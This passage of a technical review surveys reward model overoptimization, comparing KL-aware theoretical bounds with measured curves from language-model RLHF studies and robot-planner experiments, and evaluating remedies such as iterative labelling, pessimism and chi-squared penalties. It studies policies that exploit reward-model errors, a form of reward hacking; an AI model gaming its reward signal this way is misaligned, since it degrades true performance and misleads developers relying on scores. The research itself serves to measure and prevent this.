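where b is the follower's penalty coefficient and the average is over the follower's reference policy. If one alternative in 1,000 has a payoff of 1 and the rest have 0, this value is 0.002 at b = 1 and 0.31 at b = 0.1. Against a follower that optimizes fully, it is 1, so the leader treats the rare alternative as certain.

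## How well the bounds predict measured exploitation

Most of the guarantees are too loose to predict a policy's true reward numerically. They can still be useful if true reward rises and falls where the theory implies it should. Researchers check this in simulations where they know the true reward, usually because a large reward model replaces human labellers.

The table lists four questions about exploitation and what each kind of analysis predicts.

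| Question | Analyses that account for KL divergence | Analyses of the full best response |
|---|---|---|
| Does true reward rise or fall as optimization grows? | It rises while scores and true rewards are positively correlated under the current policy | Only the end point: the true reward of the top-scoring response |
| Where does it turn down? | Where that correlation reaches zero | No prediction |
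| How many labels make optimization safe? | Enough to make errors small on every response that the policy might favor | Enough to rank a best response first |
| Which remedy works best? | Pessimism, a chi-squared penalty, or labels on responses that optimization makes common | Labels on the top-scoring responses |

The correlation in the first two rows depends on the true rewards of the optimized policy's responses. The original comparisons don't determine it, so developers have to judge new responses to measure it. A formula that requires this correlation can explain a fall in true reward, but can't forecast it from the labelled data alone.

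None of the experiments below set out to compare the two kinds of analysis. The evidence on which one predicts better is therefore indirect.

### The first measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) designed the simulation that many later studies follow. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one this model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the true reward.

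Two formulas fit the average gain in true reward over the starting policy:

- best-of-n sampling: √KL · (a − b · √KL)
- PPO: √KL · (a − b · log √KL)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. But the prediction extended a curve already fitted to true rewards, so it required more than the comparisons.

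Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the theorems for a fixed positive beta don't apply to them. An analysis of full optimization describes only the limit that such a run might eventually approach, not the initial improvement. Only the bounds based on a measured divergence cover the policies from these runs.

When the team added a KL penalty, the true reward at a given divergence stayed the same. The policy stopped moving sooner, much as it would if the run were stopped early. The penalty also raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, so the gap between score and true reward grew. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

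Direct preference optimization and similar methods follow the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to their results, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit about as well as the formula. So the evidence that √KL is the right measure of distance is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the PPO formula.

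### Why true reward starts out proportional to √KL

The KL-aware theory explains the start of these curves. When beta is large, the Gibbs policy's gain in true reward is about Cov_ref(r, r̂)/beta, and its KL divergence from the reference is about Var_ref(r̂)/(2 · beta²). Eliminating beta gives

E_π̂[r] − E_ref[r] ≈ √2 · ρ · s · √KL,

where ρ is the correlation between scores and true rewards over the reference policy's responses, and s is the standard deviation of the true reward. Bakshi and Bose prove this formula in their work on robot planning. A reward model with ρ = 0.66 produces an initial gain more than nine times as large as one with ρ = 0.07, at the same distance.

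The formula explains a but not b. If scores and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the formula holds at every distance and true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for normal errors that are independent of the true reward. Because their measured curves do fall, they inferred that real errors must be of a different kind. The fall depends on errors among the highest-scoring responses, which an overall correlation barely reflects.

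In the example with the rare bad response, the formula quickly becomes inaccurate as beta falls. Scores and true rewards have a correlation of −1, so the formula correctly predicts a loss from the start. At beta = 1, it predicts a loss of 0.0014, close to the actual 0.0017. At beta = 0.1, it predicts 0.11, but the actual loss is 0.96.

Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among sampled responses, where true reward can rise and then fall, but can also improve steadily, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. An analysis of the end point alone can't distinguish these cases.

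### Robot planners that search against a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose closely tested the slope formula. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behavior. At each step, it draws 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with a learned reward model, and executes the first action of their weighted average. The weights are proportional to exp(score/beta), which makes them the Gibbs policy over the 256 plans. The planner computes these weights exactly, so incomplete policy training does not affect the results. The main experiments also used the true simulator to predict each plan's effects.

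HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated legged robots. Their reward models were trained on 2,000 pairs of recordings, which crowd workers ranked correctly 73% of the time for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other main tasks, a simulated arm opened a drawer, slid a plate or opened a window. A program supplied up to 2,000 noisy labels for each of these tasks, and 86–88% of them were correct. The two authors also labelled drawer and plate recordings without knowing their true rewards. They ranked about 98% of the drawer pairs correctly, excluding those they called ties.

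The table gives the average true return, where return is the total reward of an episode. Gentle search means beta = 3 and hard search means beta = 0.01.

| Task and labels | Imitation policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
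| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With a reward model trained on human labels, hard search on the drawer task earned 76% less than the imitation policy, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Yet this reward model had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, where accuracies ranged from 0.75 to 0.97. A replacement that read camera images ranked 87% of held-out pairs correctly, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

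Of the 300 human-labelled pairs, the 55 that the labeller called ties turned out to matter. With all 300 pairs in the correct order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. With only the other 245, also in the correct order, it never did. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead did not cause a similar drop. The planner chooses among similar plans, so it depends on the correct ordering of close pairs, which an accuracy score based on clear-cut pairs doesn't test.

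Harder search helped on the window task, where it raised true return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. On Hopper, hard search did worse than gentle search even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell later. So not every loss in the table comes from exploiting the reward model.

### How close the predictions came

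Within each task, the change in true return stayed near a curve of the form a · √KL − b · KL, the same shape as the best-of-n curve, with R² values of 0.79 to 0.99. The authors fitted a and b after measuring true returns, so these values show that the curve describes the results well but don't show that it could have been predicted in advance.

The slope formula did better than a general curve fit. In 11 of 13 settings, the predicted initial slope was within 6% of the measured one. Close agreement was likely, because ρ and s were computed using the true reward of the planner's own proposals and the formula is a mathematical approximation for small changes. The result still shows that ρ on these proposals, unlike held-out accuracy, determines whether search initially helps. The drawer model trained on 500 labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a ρ of only 0.07. The Hopper model's step-by-step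 scores had a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on the labelled data, but its ρ on the planner's proposals was 0.66.

A slope prediction that is good for individual plans may not be good for a whole episode. On the plate task, the planner's selection among 20-step plans raised the plans' true return on average, but the episode's return fell because of effects beyond the 20 steps. This problem doesn't arise when a language model writes one response and receives one score, but it might in a long conversation.

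Other differences limit what these results imply for language models. The reward models were small networks, and most results come from only 10 to 20 runs. The planner chooses among 256 plans, so its KL divergence can't exceed log 256, or about 5.5 nats, whereas PPO can move a language model much further. The planner also averages actions, but written answers can't be averaged in an equivalent way.

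### Where true reward turns down

For a Gibbs policy, true reward peaks where Cov_π̂(r, r̂) first reaches zero. To find this point, developers could ask people to rate responses from the current policy and check whether higher reward-model scores still go with better ratings. Full-optimization analyses don't provide such a test because they don't describe the intermediate policies.

KL divergence alone doesn't predict where true performance peaks. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, true return peaked at about 1.4 and 1.0 nats. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to degrade it. For a given method and reward model, however, true performance peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

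*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran PPO much further, with a 410-million-parameter policy, a true reward from a 7-billion-parameter model and a beta of only 0.0001. After one round of labelling and training, true reward dropped sharply beyond about 200 nats and ended below zero. With reward models from later rounds, it stayed positive even at large divergences. The range bound on false gains is useless beyond 2 nats, so it couldn't have distinguished the safe runs from the harmful one.

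Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on useful optimization from the number of comparisons, M. They recommend a KL divergence of about log(p · M), where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. In this formula, p represents how well labels on one prompt carry over to others, and developers cannot measure it directly. With 33,000 comparisons, the recommended divergence is 10.4 nats if p = 1 and 3.5 nats if p = 0.001.

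Their model also explains why true reward would level off, but not why it would fall. Its reward model gives each response the average of all true rewards that are plausible given the labels. Under the theoretical model's assumptions, a policy's expected score then equals its expected true reward, so even full optimization does no harm on average. Optimizing beyond log(p · M) gains little, but true reward declines only if the fitted reward model differs from this ideal average. The experiments measured how high true reward peaked, but not whether the position of the peak follows log(p · M).

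### What held-out accuracy predicts

Held-out accuracy is the most common predictor that developers can compute from labelled data alone. It works well for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. Accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

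For PPO, reward-model accuracy predicted policy quality much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models at beta = 0.05. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the most accurate reward models produced poor policies because they came from a different language model family than the policy or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The team reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these results don't show how much policy quality would have fallen with longer training.

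Other recent studies found weak correlations between accuracy and the results of training:

- *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 on three benchmarks. A measure that also checks the reward model's stated reasons reached 0.95 on one of them.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 for PPO and 0.09 to 0.26 for best-of-n. These values fit a ranking of only six reward models, too few to distinguish any of them from zero.
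- Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, whereas PPO also depends on their size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a reward model that ranked every response correctly but gave most of them similar scores. A policy that fully maximized this reward would always give the best response, but in the experiment, training with it improved the policy more slowly than training with several less accurate reward models.

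Razin and colleagues compared six reward models after one pass over the training prompts. The gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. For the first few passes, some learned reward models gave better results than the true reward, which separated the policy's responses less clearly. With longer training, the true reward gave better results than these models.

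This is some of the clearest evidence against treating a trained policy as a full best response, but it supports only part of the KL-aware theory. The theory predicts a smaller gain because compressing the scores affects a Gibbs policy much as raising beta does. Razin and colleagues, however, attribute the slow progress to small gradients. They prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, a result that would hold without any KL penalty.

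Shang and colleagues show that a short training run can protect a policy in a similar way to a penalty. Their theorem concerns a simplified policy trained by exact gradient steps without a KL penalty. Suppose a reward model is wrong only on responses that have total probability p at the start, with errors of at most M. Up to training time T, the policy then stays within a total variation distance ε of one trained on the true reward if

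p ≤ 2ε/(M · exp(10 · B² · T)),

where B bounds the size of the features. The exponential of training time appears here much as exp(1/beta) does in the bounds for Gibbs policies. A rare bad response can therefore be harmless in a short run even if a full best response would always give it.

They also prove that some errors help. If the initial policy often produces a mediocre response and rarely produces the best one, training on the true reward can make the policy settle on the mediocre response for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay. The exact formula for the Gibbs policy's loss assumes that training finishes, and under that assumption no error can raise the regularized value.

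Based on this analysis, Shang and colleagues propose an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training would rarely make such a response more common. This measure usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

### How many labels make optimization safe

Bakshi and Bose measured a threshold for one task, the drawer, where the initial slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic labels and turned positive at about 1,200 labels. With 2,000 labels, true return on this task was 899 under gentle search and 948 under hard search. The same number of labels was not enough on the plate task, where hard search cut true return from 977 to 319.

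They also adapt the error bound of Zhu and colleagues to derive a sufficient number of labels for a linear reward. Up to constants and a small correction, it is

n > C · (d + log(1/δ))/(γ² · v),

where d is the number of features, C measures how much more the planner's proposals vary than the labelled pairs, and v is the variance of the scores over the proposals. Suppose d = 10, δ = 5%, and rewards for two recordings can differ by up to 5. With C, v and the unspecified constant all set to 1, the formula requires about 290,000 labels, compared with the 1,200 measured on the drawer. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the experiment used a neural network. But the formula's dependence on C has some support, since labels from the planner's own trajectories were far more useful. With 250 ordinary labels and 250 on those trajectories, hard search earned 834 instead of 504.

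For language models, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but the constants a and b didn't vary regularly with the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues propose a simpler law for the highest true reward that optimization can reach. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

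s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2 · p · M))).

The limit from K equals the slope formula with ρ = 1. M sets a limit because M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2 · p · M suit the prompt, and the labels contain no information about the rest. The expected maximum of m independent normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most s · √(2 · log m). The team also proves that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of the bound.

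Experiments testing the proposed law for peak gain, a + b · √log M, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Optimization used either best-of-n or reweighting of 8,192 responses per prompt according to the Gibbs formula. For the smallest reward model with best-of-n, the law fit the peak gain with an R² of 0.992. A linear fit in log M was almost as good, at 0.990, but linear fits in √M and M were worse, at 0.803 and 0.571. Across all settings, the R² of the proposed law ranged from 0.947 to 0.992.

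These fits use two free constants, so they test the law's shape but not the size of the gain. Finding each peak also requires the true reward, so developers with only preference comparisons could not have located the best n. The law fitted well even though the simulation violated the theory's assumption that true rewards are normally distributed.

The law implies slow progress, since with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound by only 37%. The earlier sample-complexity theorems suggest instead that the true reward levels off, with the gap to a fixed comparison policy shrinking as 1/√M or 1/M. Aouad and colleagues didn't fit such a curve, but it would probably fit their data worse. On ten points spaced like theirs and lying exactly on the √log M curve, a − b/√M reaches an R² of only about 0.89 at best. One possible reason for the difference is that the sample-complexity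 theorems assume a fixed class of reward functions that contains the true reward. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, learning about one response gives no information about another, so there is always more to learn.

No study has measured how many labels a full best response would need in the same settings. The closest evidence comes from hard search at beta = 0.01, where the planner gives most weight to the few top-scoring plans. Hard search against the drawer model became safe at 2,000 labels, but it is a full best response only among 256 samples.

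### Which remedy works best

Labelling the responses that optimization favors is the remedy with the most consistent support. It helped most in the robot study and also did well in the envelope-sampling experiments. Both kinds of analysis imply that it should help, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

Wolf and colleagues tested how to use the new labels over four rounds of training. In each round, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts and retrained the reward model. Training on all comparisons so far worked clearly better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. This agrees with the regret theorems, which require the algorithm to keep its old data. Using only the newest comparisons still gave much better results than a single round, so the theoretically possible alternation between good and bad policies did not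 appear. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The results also depended on which policy each round started from, which the theorems don't account for. Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest option. Continuing from the previous policy often failed, because a policy that had exploited one reward model didn't recover when trained on a better one. If every round ended at the exact Gibbs policy, the starting policy would make no difference.

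Pessimism and chi-squared penalties have had mixed results. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little in the iterated experiments, though ensembles helped more when the reward models were larger. In the robot study, subtracting the standard deviation of five reward models' scores from their mean raised the drawer result at hard search from 504 to 801. On the plate task, the same method scored 406, slightly below the 436 without it. With human labels, the method opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. Disagreement among the reward models understated the actual error by a factor of up to 2.8, as expected from the analysis of shared errors.

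Chi-squared weights helped on HalfCheetah but not on the drawer task or with human labels. At the same KL divergence, they earned about as much true return as exponential weights. Their advantage came mostly from staying closer to the reference policy, which matches what Gao and colleagues found for the KL penalty. The theory correctly predicts that a chi-squared penalty is safer at the same beta, but the stronger prediction, a better trade-off between safety and improvement, did not appear in these planners.

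Bakshi and Bose also tested a rule that sets the strength of search from a small number of new labels. It builds on the variance bound. If the reward model's error has a standard deviation of e over the proposals, the guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus e · √χ². Chi-squared weights maximize this guarantee when

beta · √χ² = e.

If e is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the rule gives every plan equal weight.

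To estimate e, a judge ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals once, before the robot starts work. Let c be the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the judge. For normally distributed scores and rewards, the correlation between them is

ρ̂ = sin(π · (c − 1/2)),

where π is the number 3.14. The rule then sets e to √(1 − ρ̂²) times the standard deviation of the scores at the current step. If the reward model agrees with the judge on 75 of 100 pairs, ρ̂ is 0.71, and so is the factor. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner doesn't search.

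With pairs ranked by the true reward, this method was the safest in the study. It succeeded in all 50 runs on both the drawer and the plate task, with average returns of 840 and 959. Hard search with the same five reward models averaged 611 and 351. The imitation policy alone averaged 898 and 1,111, so the rule prevented most of the loss from hard search but still did worse than not searching. It also missed much of the possible gain on the window task.

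With only 100 pairs and a true correlation of 0.07, as on the drawer task, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so many calibration sets would lead to either no search or too much. The result also depends on who judges the pairs. With one author's rankings, the rule relied on a reward model trained on that author's own labels, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. It opened in all ten with the other author's rankings, and also with the first author's rankings after correcting for the many pairs that author had called ties.

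In principle, the rule could set the strength of a chi-squared penalty for a language model, using people's rankings of pairs of its responses. The robot's proposals always surround the imitation policy's current plan, so a judge can sample them before any search. A judge could also sample a language model's reference responses in advance, but 100 pairs would usually miss a rare bad response, so the rule could still rely on a reward model that overrates it.
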